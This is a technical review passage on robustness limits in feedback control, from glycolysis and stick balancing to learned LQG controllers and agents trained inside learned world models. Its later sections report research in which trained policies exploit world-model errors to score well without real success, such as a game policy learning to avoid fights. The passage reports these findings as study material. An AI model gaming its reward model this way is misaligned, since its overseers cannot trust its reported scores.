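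Leong and Doyle also argue that poorer robustness unavoidably leads to larger oscillations. Milton and colleagues have another explanation for the regular 0.6 to 0.8 Hz sway they observed. Their best balancers did not seem to respond to tilts of less than about 0.8 degrees, and a controller that switches on only beyond such a threshold can oscillate for that reason alone.

### Random numbers of molecules

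The glycolysis model treats concentrations as continuous, but a cell may contain only a few dozen copies of a regulatory molecule, which it makes and destroys at random times. In 2010 Ioannis Lestas, Glenn Vinnicombe and Johan Paulsson published a limit on how far feedback can suppress the resulting fluctuations.

Suppose a cell makes a molecule one copy at a time, and each copy lasts for an average time $\tau$. If the cell makes copies at a constant rate, the variance of the number of copies equals its mean. Now suppose the cell uses feedback. It detects the molecule only through signalling events, which each copy triggers at random at rate $\alpha$, and it can use the whole history of those events to adjust production in any way. Let $v$ be the ratio of variance to mean under this feedback.

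An argument like the one behind the data-rate theorem gives the limit. If the number of copies hardly varies, the signalling rate hardly varies either, so the events carry little information. They supply at most $\alpha v$ nats per unit time (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Tracking the number well enough to reach $v$ takes at least $(1/v-1)/\tau$. Therefore

$$\frac1v - 1 \le \alpha\tau v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \ge \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4\alpha\tau}}.$$

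The product $\alpha\tau$ is the number of signalling events per copy of the controlled molecule. When $\alpha\tau$ is large, the smallest possible standard deviation is roughly proportional to $(\alpha\tau)^{-1/4}$. Halving the standard deviation takes at least 12 signalling events per copy, and reducing it tenfold takes at least 9,900.

The limit covers nonlinear controllers with unlimited memory, but it assumes that the cell controls only production, that the signalling rate is proportional to the number of copies, and that this number is large enough to vary almost continuously. Lestas and colleagues pointed out that cells transcribe some regulatory genes tens of thousands of times per cell cycle, as if to improve accuracy through sheer volume. That fits the theory, although a high transcription rate may have other causes and does not show that the fluctuations are near the minimum.

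### How organisms ease the trade-off

A buffer is a reserve of molecules that releases a substance when the substance's level falls and absorbs it when the level rises. Muscle cells, for example, buffer ATP with creatine phosphate. Edward Hancock, Jordan Ang and colleagues showed in 2017 that buffering and feedback complement each other. Feedback corrects slow disturbances but can become unstable, while buffering absorbs fast disturbances and stabilizes the feedback.

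The glycolysis model shows the effect if a fast buffer supplies $B$ further units of ATP for every unit by which the level falls. The ATP level then changes $1+B$ times more slowly, and the minimum steady-state error becomes

$$\frac{q}{(1+B)k+g(1+q)}.$$

With $k=3$ and $g=0$, buffering with $B=2$ raises the tolerable inhibition $h$ from 4 to 10 and lowers the minimum error from 1/3 to 1/9. The minimum peak of $|S|$ falls from 1.55 to 1.20 because the unstable pole becomes slower while the right-half-plane zero stays in place. The buffer reduces the steady-state error only by allowing stronger feedback. The cell has to make the buffer molecules, and Hancock and colleagues found that a buffer can add molecular noise.

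Extra feedback loops help in a similar way. Inhibiting PK slows the unstable pole but leaves the zero at $k/q$. If $q=a=1$ and $h-1$ is less than $2g$, the model is stable for every positive $k$, so random variation in enzyme levels cannot make it oscillate. Chandra and colleagues report that most estimates for the real enzymes satisfy this condition.

A faster loop can also take over part of the task. Leong and Doyle suggest holding the head still and shaking a hand in front of the eyes, then holding the hand still and shaking the head at the same rate. The hand looks more blurred when it moves, because the eyes must follow it by vision. When the head moves, a much faster reflex, driven by the balance organs of the inner ear, steadies the eyes. Organisms also use prediction. For example, an internal clock prepares the body for sunrise, and its oscillation is one that clearly has a purpose.

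### "Robust yet fragile"

Around 2000, Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a broader account of fragility in complex systems, called highly optimized tolerance. In their main example, a designer plants trees on a grid where sparks are more common in some places than in others. The layout with the highest average yield has dense stands separated by firebreaks, which are concentrated where sparks are common. Most fires stay small, but the forest is vulnerable to a change in where the sparks fall or to a gap in a firebreak.

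As a simple example, suppose a system divides one unit of protection between two hazards, and a hazard that receives a share $r$ causes a loss of $1/r$. If 99 percent of events are of the first kind, the average loss is lowest when the first hazard gets 91 percent of the protection. That average is 1.2, compared with 2 for an equal split. But if the frequencies are reversed, the optimized system loses 10.9 on average, while the equal split still loses 2.

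This system is fragile because it minimizes average loss under one assumed set of hazard frequencies, whereas the waterbed effect comes from Bode's integral, which constrains every linear controller. In the example, giving the first hazard 75 percent raises the expected loss from 1.2 to 1.36 but cuts the loss under reversed frequencies from 10.9 to 4.0. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer made this criticism of the forest model in 2002. When they added risk aversion to the designer's objective, very large fires became far less likely.

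Carlson and Doyle also showed that optimization produces power laws, distributions in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. But a power law is weak evidence of optimization, because many other processes produce one. For example, Chandra's thesis reports that the number of regulatory links per gene in bacteria follows a power law, and that a simulation combining random gene duplication with gene transfer between organisms reproduced it without optimizing anything.

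### Has selection reached the limits?

Chandra, Buzi and Doyle wrote in an earlier conference paper that evolution has "apparently fine-tuned" glycolysis to reach the optimal performance bound. Their evidence is that the model satisfies the Poisson integral constraint with equality. But equality cannot show tuning, because every stabilizing linear controller achieves it if it adds no unstable poles of its own. In the model, constant inhibition gives the same weighted area whether $h$ is well inside the stable range or just short of oscillation.

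The enzyme estimates, however, suggest that the pathway operates away from the limit. If $h-1$ is less than $2g$, the pathway is always some distance from oscillation, and its steady-state error is larger than the minimum for its values of $k$ and $g$. This could be a sensible safety margin, but a theory is hard to test if operating at the limit and operating away from it both count as signs of good design.

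Stick balancers may operate with a smaller stability margin. In simulations by Milton and colleagues, the feedback gains that best matched expert balancing were close to instability, and they also minimized a cost function that combined fingertip movement and corrective force. However, the researchers chose that cost function. The experts also acquired the skill through weeks of practice, so the result is evidence about learning more than about natural selection.

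A claim that an organism is optimal depends on the choice of objective. In *Robust Performance in Biophysical Networks*, Francis Doyle (a chemical engineer, not John Doyle) and Stelling (2005) applied structured singular values to a signalling pathway in cells. The pathway met their performance specification despite parameter errors of 4.8 percent in one operating state and 16.2 percent in another. They had to invent the specification, and they warn that the objectives of natural systems are difficult to recover. For example, the objective for one neuron's internal clock probably differs from that for 10,000 synchronized neurons.

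Erez Dekel and Uri Alon (2005) found more direct evidence of selection in a simpler problem. They measured how much *E. coli* bacteria's growth slows when they make the proteins that digest lactose, and how much the proteins speed up growth when lactose is present. They used these measurements to predict the best protein level for several lactose concentrations. They then let the bacteria evolve, and within a few hundred generations the populations reached the predicted levels. This shows that selection can tune a protein level to the best balance between the two effects on growth, but the experiment did not involve a stability limit.

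A comparable test for glycolysis would alter $h$, $g$ or $k$ by mutation and measure how fast the mutants grow under fluctuating demand. Chandra and colleagues proposed mutating the enzymes but did not run the experiment. The closest evidence comes from Dodd and Kralj, who found that oscillating yeast cells budded more slowly than the others. This suggests that oscillation slows growth, although something else could have caused both the oscillation and the slower budding.

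## Controllers learned from data

An engineer who cannot derive a plant's model from physics can fit one to recorded data. The simplest way to use the fitted model is certainty equivalence, which means computing the controller that would be optimal if the model were exactly right. This can be risky because, as Doyle's counterexample shows, an optimal controller may tolerate almost no model error. More data make the error smaller, so the risk depends on how much data it takes to bring the error within the controller's tolerance.

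### How an estimation error affects the cost

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example with a single unknown number. The true plant is

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

with noise of unit variance, and the cost is the long-run average of $x^2 + 1000u^2$. The designer does not know the growth factor 1.05 and has to estimate it. The table gives the certainty-equivalent controller $u = -kx$ for several estimates, and its cost on the true plant.

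| Estimated growth factor | Gain $k$ | Average cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 0.042 | infinite |
| 1.03 | 0.072 | 142 |
| 1.05 (correct) | 0.106 | 112 |
| 1.07 | 0.142 | 120 |
| 1.09 | 0.177 | 136 |

If the estimate is 0.04 too high, the controller acts more strongly than necessary and the cost rises by 21 percent. If it is 0.04 too low, the controller is too weak to stabilize the plant, and the state grows without limit.

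Close to the correct value, the excess cost (the amount above the optimum) is roughly proportional to the square of the error, because the cost is at its minimum there. With $\hat\theta$ as the estimate and $\theta$ as the true value, it is about

$$\tfrac12 H(\hat\theta-\theta)^2,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the second derivative of the true cost with respect to the value used in the design. In this example $H$ is about 63,000.

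### A lower bound for every learning algorithm

In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee and colleagues ask how small any algorithm can make the excess cost when the controller has only noisy, incomplete measurements. The algorithm receives $N$ independent recordings of the plant and returns a linear controller. For large enough $N$, its expected excess cost on the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the one of interest is at least

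$$\frac14\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H\,\mathrm{FI}^{-1})}{N}.$$

FI is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one recording provides about the unknown parameters. With a single unknown, the bound is $H/(4N\,\mathrm{FI})$, where $H$ measures how sensitive the cost is to an error in the parameter and $N$ is the amount of data. A parameter that is harder to estimate has a smaller FI, which makes the bound larger. With several unknowns, the trace sums such terms, so a parameter that is hard to estimate does little harm if the cost barely depends on it.

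The theorem considers a neighbourhood of plants because an algorithm could be perfect on one plant by ignoring the data and always returning the best controller for that plant, though it would do poorly on the others. The bound also applies to methods that never estimate a model, and to those that feed a long history of measurements into a learning algorithm. It does not cover a controller that keeps learning after deployment.

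Certainty equivalence nearly attains the bound. As $N$ grows, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches $1/(N\,\mathrm{FI})$, so the expected excess cost approaches $H/(2N\,\mathrm{FI})$ as long as the resulting controller stabilizes the plant. Lee and colleagues therefore call certainty equivalence asymptotically optimal. The two formulas differ by a factor of two, so the theorem does not rule out a somewhat better method, but it does rule out one whose excess cost falls faster than $1/N$.

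The quadratic formula is asymptotic and can be very inaccurate when the error is not small enough. In the scalar example, it predicts an excess cost of 50 for an error of 0.04 in either direction, but the actual excess cost is 24 in one direction and infinite in the other. The bound also applies only once $N$ exceeds a threshold, and the paper gives no tight estimate of that threshold. Below it, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do better than a learned one.

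### Plants that are hard to learn

The formula makes it possible to check whether plants that are fragile in the classical sense also need a lot of data. Lee and colleagues begin with a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example,

$$A = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix}0\\\theta\end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

where the unknown $\theta$ is the strength of the actuator and its true value is 1. The variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort both equal $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the optimal cost settles at a constant, 29, but the Hessian grows as

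$$H \approx 2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}.$$

The recordings do not become more informative to compensate, as long as the same controller collects them. Reducing $\sigma$ by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by 1,000, even though a smaller $\sigma$ means a better sensor and a lower control cost.

The exponent comes from the interaction between the regulator and the filter. Each has a mode that is multiplied by $\lambda = 1-\sqrt\sigma$ at every step, so its response to a disturbance would decay as $\lambda^t$ on its own. An error in the actuator strength lets one mode drive the other, and the combined response is $t\lambda^t$. The sum of the squares of $\lambda^t$ grows as $1/(1-\lambda)$, or $\sigma^{-1/2}$, while that of $t\lambda^t$ grows as $1/(1-\lambda)^3$, or $\sigma^{-3/2}$.

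With $\sigma = 0.01$, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is just 0.1 percent stronger than estimated. A controller that could measure both states would tolerate an increase of almost 10 percent, and its Hessian grows only as $\sigma^{-1/2}$. Lee and colleagues concede that their example is contrived, but they also found a stable plant with the same exponent, although its Hessian is about 800 times smaller.

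In that example the objective causes the fragility, and adding fictitious noise would remove it but somewhat worsen nominal performance. No choice of objective removes the difficulty caused by a right-half-plane zero close to the plant's poles. The next plant, also in discrete time, has two poles at 1 and such a zero at $1+\xi$, just outside the unit circle. As $\xi$ shrinks, the Hessian grows at least as fast as $\xi^{-7}$. The Fisher information also grows, because larger state movements make the recordings more informative, but no faster than $\xi^{-3}$. The lower bound on the excess cost therefore grows at least as fast as $\xi^{-4}/N$.

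The plant becomes harder to control even with a perfect model, as the earlier bounds suggest, and its optimal cost grows as fast as $\xi^{-3}$. Relative to that cost, the penalty for learning still scales as $\xi^{-1}/N$, so halving the distance between the zero and the poles at least doubles the data needed to come within, say, 10 percent of the optimum.

### Choosing the sensor and the experiment

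A plant can also be hard to learn because the recordings contain little information about the parameter that matters. In another example from Lee and colleagues, a sensor measures $x_1 + s x_2$, and the unknown parameter is the growth factor of $x_1$. As $s$ increases, the optimal cost approaches 28, while the Hessian grows as $86s$ and the Fisher information falls as $1/s^2$. Doubling $s$ then requires eight times as much data. Adding random probing inputs with a standard deviation of 100 makes each recording almost 1,000 times as informative, but doubling $s$ still requires eight times as much data.

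For a similar plant with different noise, Lee and colleagues treat $s$ as a choice of sensor. Between 0 and 3, a larger $s$ makes the plant easier to control and less sensitive to errors, but it also makes the unknown parameter harder to estimate. A larger $s$ therefore becomes preferable as the amount of data, $N$, grows. An engineer with few recordings should accept a sensor that is worse for control if it is better for learning. Calculating the best $s$ requires the true value of the unknown parameter, so in practice the engineer would have to plan for a range of values.

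Good control can make data uninformative. Suppose that the plant is $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + w_t$ and that the controller always applies $u_t = -kx_t$. The data then determine $a - bk$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. Raising $b$ by a small amount and $a$ by $k$ times that amount would leave the data the same but change the best controller. Adding a little random variation to $u_t$ makes it possible to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately, which no amount of data from the original controller would allow.

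### When hedging pays

Fujinami and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with two ways of hedging against estimation errors. Both start from a region that contains the true parameters with high probability. Robust control minimizes the largest excess cost over this region. Domain randomization, a popular method in robotics, minimizes the average cost over plants drawn at random from it.

In the scalar example, if only the growth factor is unknown and the data come from the plant under its best controller, the standard error of the estimated growth factor after $n$ steps is about $0.33/\sqrt n$. Certainty equivalence fails whenever the estimate falls below about 1.016, which has roughly a 15 percent chance of happening after 100 steps. Adding 0.04 to every estimate as a hedge cuts that chance to about 1 percent.

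After 1,000 steps, a controller designed without the hedge has about a 0.05 percent chance of failure, and when it does not fail, its excess cost averages about 3 percent. Still adding 0.04 raises the excess cost to about 21 percent. A hedge should therefore shrink as data accumulate. A very wide hedge performs poorly from the start. A controller designed for a growth factor of 1.8 stabilizes every plant with a growth factor between 0.3 and 1.8, but its cost on the true plant is 14 times the optimum.

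Fujinami and colleagues proved results consistent with this picture. If the uncertainty region shrinks at the right rate, domain randomization matches the $1/N$ rate of certainty equivalence, including its dependence on the plant, up to a constant factor. Their bound for robust control also falls as $1/N$, but it is larger when a few parameters matter much more than the rest. They suspect that robust control does perform worse in that case, but they have not proved it.

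In 500 simulations of a slightly unstable plant with three states, both hedged methods stabilized the plant with fewer recordings than certainty equivalence needed. As data accumulated, domain randomization caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control improved more slowly. The two methods tested on a pendulum showed the same pattern. Domain randomization's advantage with little data has so far been shown only in experiments, because its theorem requires at least as much data as the one for certainty equivalence.

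A controller that learns while it operates can also perform well without allowing for errors in its model. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) studies a special class of linear-quadratic problems in which the total performance lost to learning grows only as a power of the logarithm of time.

### A wrong model class

All these results in favour of certainty equivalence assume that the model is exactly right for some choice of parameters. Lee and colleagues change their Doyle-type example so that this assumption fails. The designer now takes the second entry of $B$ to be $1+\varepsilon$, when it is really 1, and uses the data to estimate only the first entry. That estimate converges to the correct value, but the error in the second entry remains. The excess cost is then proportional to $\varepsilon^2H$, with no division by $N$.

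Since $H$ grows as $\sigma^{-3/2}$, a tiny fixed error in the model can degrade performance by an arbitrarily large amount when $\sigma$ is small. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and an assumed strength 0.1 percent too low, the loop is unstable no matter how much data the designer collects. Confidence regions based on sampling error give no protection, because they shrink around the wrong model.

Leaving out part of the plant can have a similar effect. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) analyses a method that saves data by learning only the unstable modes of a large plant and treating the stable remainder as unknown. The method is safe under a stated condition, but if the condition fails, then for every controller some stable remainder destabilizes the loop, even if the learner knows the unstable part perfectly. The suggested remedy is to learn some of the stable modes too.

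Hedging therefore helps mainly when data are scarce or the model class is wrong. The theory is much better developed for scarce data. Fujinami and colleagues leave the wrong-model case open, although they consider it a key reason domain randomization succeeds in robotics.

### Balancing a pole from camera images

In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021), Xu, Lee and colleagues tested whether the classical limits predict how difficult a task is for learned controllers. They simulated a 1-metre pole on a cart and hid its upper part, so the controller could track only the highest visible point. As in Leong and Doyle's analysis of stick balancing, tracking a lower point adds a right-half-plane zero and moves it closer to the system's unstable pole.

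The controller received either the exact position of the visible point or an estimate from depth or colour images. A neural network trained on 40,000 images produced the estimates, with typical errors of 0.03 percent of the range for depth images and 0.25 percent for colour. One set of controllers came from reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, and the other from H-infinity design applied to a linear model fitted to data. A trial succeeded if the pole stayed up for 10 seconds.

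The table lists success rates in percent for exact positions, depth images and colour images, in that order. The minimum peak of $|T|$ comes from the bound for a pole and a zero.

| Visible height | Minimum peak of $\lvert T\rvert$ | Reinforcement learning | H-infinity design |
|---:|---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100 / 100 / 58 | 76 / 66 / 35 |
| 0.9 m | 2.0 | 100 / 99 / 1 | 57 / 41 / 31 |
| 0.8 m | 2.8 | 100 / 69 / 0 | 26 / 0 / 0 |
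| 0.7 m | 3.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Success falls as the bound rises, and for reinforcement learning it falls sooner when sensing is noisier. This fits the theory, because a higher peak of $|T|$ amplifies sensor noise more. Reinforcement learning also took longer to train at lower heights.

But the bound does not explain every failure. At 0.7 metres both methods failed even with exact measurements, when there was no sensor noise to amplify. A minimum peak of 3.7 does not make balancing impossible, since the human experts in the earlier stick-balancing study balanced sticks with minimum peaks above 4. A better algorithm, longer training or a longer track might have succeeded.

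The H-infinity design stopped improving before 20,000 data points, whereas reinforcement learning needed more than 500,000. The H-infinity design usually performed worse because its linear model was accurate only near the upright position. At 0.9 metres with depth images, at least half of its trials ended within three time steps, though at least a quarter lasted the full 500. More data would not have helped a linear model. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly richer model could match reinforcement learning with far less data, but they did not test this.

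### Newer tests in simulation

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) also uses the cart and pole, and varies how much the designer knows about the plant. In one setting, reinforcement learning outperformed a predictive controller that used the nominal model. In others, learning brought no improvement, either because the nominal controller was already good enough or because the learner could not achieve the gains that better knowledge of the plant would have allowed. A large model error therefore does not by itself make learning worthwhile.

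Most comparisons between learned and classical controllers measure only tracking or reward, so a controller with no safety margin can still score well. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* that control effort and robustness should be tested too, and they include gain and delay margins in their benchmark.

In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested robustness by changing the plant. They gave AI coding agents an hour to write a controller as an ordinary program, without neural networks, and compared the results with policies trained by reinforcement learning. On a simulated two-legged walker, the agents' highest-scoring controller earned 5,265 points, against 4,701 for the learned policy. But the agents' controller failed every trial when the torso was 20 percent heavier, the motors 20 percent weaker, friction 30 percent lower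 or gravity 10 percent stronger. An earlier controller that scored 3,254 passed every trial under each of the four changes.

The humanoid results suggest that this trade-off is less steep than it looks. Controllers written only for a high score earned up to 6,351 points, but all of them failed with weaker motors. When the task also required robustness, two of nine sessions produced controllers that passed all the tests, scoring 6,027 and 5,624, both above the learned policy's 5,579. Much of the fragility therefore came from leaving robustness out of the specification. Domain randomization failed this combined test, but it produced the only controller that withstood pushes of 100 newtons.

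These results cover particular programs in a simulator, and each reinforcement-learning policy came from a single training run, so better combinations of score and robustness may exist.

The agents also relied too heavily on small samples. In 42 of the 115 unsuccessful sessions, the controller had passed its last practice run on five random starting conditions, then failed on the 40 used for grading. After five successes in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 45 percent, and it takes 40 successes to lower it to 7 percent.

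### Generalization as robust performance

A learned controller generalizes if it works in situations outside its training data. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, connects this idea with feedback theory by analyzing the effect of changing one training sample. The change alters the learned rule slightly, and the difference acts as a disturbance at every step. If the loop multiplies existing differences by a factor $q < 1$ at each step and the altered rule adds at most $\zeta_N$, the gap between the two trajectories never exceeds $\zeta_N/(1-q)$. This bound follows from the same geometric series as in the small-gain theorem.

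For many learning methods, $\zeta_N$ is proportional to $1/N$. Fabiani's general theorem replaces $1/(1-q)$ with a gain computed by robust control methods. This gain also works for loops that do not shrink every difference at every step. If the product of $\zeta_N$ and this gain is small, performance on the training data is a good guide to performance on new data from the same source.

The same analysis applies to the training algorithm, which is also a feedback loop. Adding momentum, so that each update continues partly in the direction of the last, can speed up convergence. In Fabiani's calculations, some settings that converge faster also have a much larger gain from changes in the data.

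Fabiani tested the bound on a controller that learned to imitate an expert's correction to a linear feedback law. The size of the training set, $N$, ranged from 25 to 1,000 samples. For each size, Fabiani replaced single samples in 30 different ways and ran the loop for 40 steps. Both the change in the learned rule and the resulting gap in the final state fell roughly as $1/N$.

This kind of stability does not make a controller correct, since a rule that ignores its data is perfectly insensitive to them. Nor does it guarantee a safety margin. In Fabiani's example, the linearized loop under the expert's own correction is

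$$\begin{bmatrix}1.1 & 0.2\\ -1.15 & 0.7\end{bmatrix},$$

whose two eigenvalues have magnitude exactly 1. The expert's loop is on the edge of instability near its resting point, and more data only bring the learned controller closer to it.

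## Agents optimized against a learned world model

Many AI agents learn to act inside a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment responds to actions. The agent can then practise its policy (its rule for choosing actions) in millions of simulated situations that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to try for real. The world model plays the same role as the nominal model in control design. It is imperfect, and optimization tends to find policies that benefit from its errors. A policy that guards against those errors scores lower in the model but works better in the real environment. This suggests that if developers keep whatever works in the real environment, policies that guard against model errors will gradually replace those that strictly maximize the model's score.

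Mathematics and experiments support the early steps of this argument quite well. The last step, about selection, has much less behind it.

### How far a predicted return can be wrong

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the gap between a policy's predicted and real returns. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$. The largest possible return is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also roughly the number of steps that matter. Let $V^\pi$ be the real return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat V^\pi$ the return the model predicts. If the model knows the rewards, and for every state and action it misplaces at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability of the next state, then

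$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi| \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Because the denominator is squared, the maximum gap grows quickly with the horizon. For $\delta = 0.01$, it is 0.9 out of 10 at a horizon of 10 steps, but 99 out of 100 at 100 steps, where the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic. They follow the same policy in the model and in reality and track how much the two distributions over states overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps, and only the rest can earn different rewards. Adding up the steps gives

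$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi| \le \sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\left[1-(1-\delta)^t\right] = \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

For a horizon of 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the maximum gap falls from 99 to 50. No smaller bound is possible, because a pair of environments reaches this one. In the first, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1. In the second, it has a chance $\delta$ at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward.

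The lemma concerns one fixed policy. An agent instead picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that looks best in the model, and this may differ from the policy $\pi^*$ that is best in reality. Since $\hat V^{\hat\pi} \ge \hat V^{\pi^*}$,

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \left(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\right)+\left(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\right).$$

The loss from using the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the best one is at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues $\hat\pi$, so it can be up to twice the model's largest error in valuing a policy. The agent chose $\hat\pi$ because its predicted value $\hat V^{\hat\pi}$ was high, which makes a large overvaluation more likely.

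### Choosing the best of 1,000 plans

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans whose true values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its model's estimate of each value has an independent error from the same distribution, so the estimates have variance 2. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers averages 3.24, so the winning plan's estimated value averages $3.24\sqrt2$, or about 4.6.

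Value and error contribute equally to the variance of the estimates, so on average half of any high estimate is error. The winner's true value is about 2.3. Each estimate was unbiased, so the overvaluation comes entirely from picking the maximum. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the winner looks worth $3.24\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ and is worth $3.24/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$:

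| Error variance | Winner looks worth | Winner is worth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Searching more plans still helps here. With a million plans and an error variance of 1, the model values the winner at about 6.9, but its true value is about 3.4. Search helps less if the model is occasionally very wrong. Suppose it also overvalues one plan in a hundred, picked at random, by 10. Among 1,000 plans, about ten are overvalued this way, and one of them almost certainly wins. The model values that plan at about 12, but its true value is about 1.1, no more than an agent could expect from searching ten plans with the ordinary model.

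Learned models tend to have errors of this second kind, because they can be badly wrong where training data were sparse. A policy search can also explore those regions.

This loss is statistical and shrinks with more data. If the error variance falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data $N$, the value lost by choosing the wrong plan eventually does too. Even perfect knowledge of the plant would not change Bode's area, which, with the usual roll-off, depends only on the loop's unstable poles. Better knowledge can help the designer spread the amplification but not remove it. The two effects can still interact, because fragile plants can need far more data, as Lee and colleagues showed.

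### Models that reverse a ranking

Model exploitation occurs when optimization turns a model's errors into apparent success. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy discovering transitions that the model misestimates and earning returns from them that it can't get in the real environment.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if its predicted returns rank two policies in the opposite order from their real returns. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction, the two rankings either agree everywhere or reverse some pair, unless one of them ties all policies. A model that fails to distinguish some policies that really differ, but not all policies, must therefore reverse another pair. This happens because when predicted and real returns increase in different directions, some small change of policy raises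 one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent these reversals.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it is less alarming than the title. The reversal may be tiny, and an optimizer need not end up at it. So the paper also asks when the model and reality can disagree about a pair by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. With rewards between 0 and 1, they cannot as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

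$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

This is the horizon at which Lobel and Parr's bound equals $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the reward of one perfect step, a model with $\delta = 0.01$ is safe for 11 steps, and one a hundred times more accurate is safe for 101. In the worst case, planning ten times further ahead therefore requires about a hundred times the accuracy.

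### Policies that exploited their models

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found that a controller trained inside a learned world model exploited the model's errors, so they made the model's simulations noisier to discourage this. Recent experiments show the same exploitation in larger systems.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in a world model fitted to recorded data, without using the robot or a physics simulator during policy training. The model had an ensemble of five prediction heads, which tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the team subtracted $\lambda$ times the variance of their predictions from the reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but on the true dynamics the robot collided with things or could not walk. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above,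 it stood still or shuffled. At $\lambda = 1$ it walked well. The team then trained a policy from about an hour of recordings of the real robot and ran it on the hardware.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, built a world model of a computer game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. Kieto trained the policy only on imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps and tested it in the real game against a fixed opponent. Early versions won no real games. Later versions won about half of their real games from one side of the map, but repeatedly collapsed to almost no wins within four to six updates, with no sign of this in the imagined results. During the collapse, the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23.

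In real games, kills and deaths did track wins, with correlations above 0.8, but the policy was learning not to fight. The world model over-rewarded heroes for gaining experience safely, and the training score penalized deaths to discourage recklessness. Both contributed to the failure because they made avoiding fights score very well in the simulated games.

The model also overestimated how many towers would fall in the final policy's own games. Its predictions were about right for its training games, but for the final policy's games it predicted 1.79 times the actual number. Retraining on recent real games lowered this ratio to 1.16. Kieto then froze both versions of the model and trained the same starting policy in each. That policy had won 53 percent of its real games before this training. It won 49 percent after training in the old model and 58 percent after training in the retrained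 one.

The complete system retrained the model, removed the death penalty, and added an anchor, a penalty for drifting from the policy with the best real results so far. It won 70 percent of games from the favoured side and none from the other. When the fixed opponent plays itself, the favoured side wins every game. In a separate comparison with one run per variant, removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and the anchor prevented it.

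A policy that exploits errors in its learned model can still work in reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot policies that partly collapsed into nonsensical actions that scored well in a learned video model, yet often still worked on the real robot. It suggests that the policies also learned something useful, and that the situations in which they misbehaved never arose in reality. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), robot policies improved when trained inside learned models, though less than when trained in the simulator those models imitate. On a real bottle-lifting task, two policies trained in learned models completed 25 and 30 percent of the stages, compared with 10 percent for the policy they started from.

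### What the safeguards cost and achieve

No policy can score higher in the model than the model's optimal policy, so guarding against model errors never raises the nominal score. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) measured this trade-off on the same kind of robot. A larger penalty on uncertain predictions narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated results but lowered the imagined task reward. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that act on camera images and instructions, penalizing parts of an imagined run that look badly hallucinated.

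The best evidence that the real score often doesn't improve comes from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025). Its agent, NEUBAY, learns from recorded data alone. Most methods for this setting penalize actions that the data do not cover, but NEUBAY does not. It trains on an ensemble of 100 models, treats each as a possible description of the real environment, and maximizes the average return over them. Its policy uses the history of the episode so far, so it can infer during use which of the models fits.

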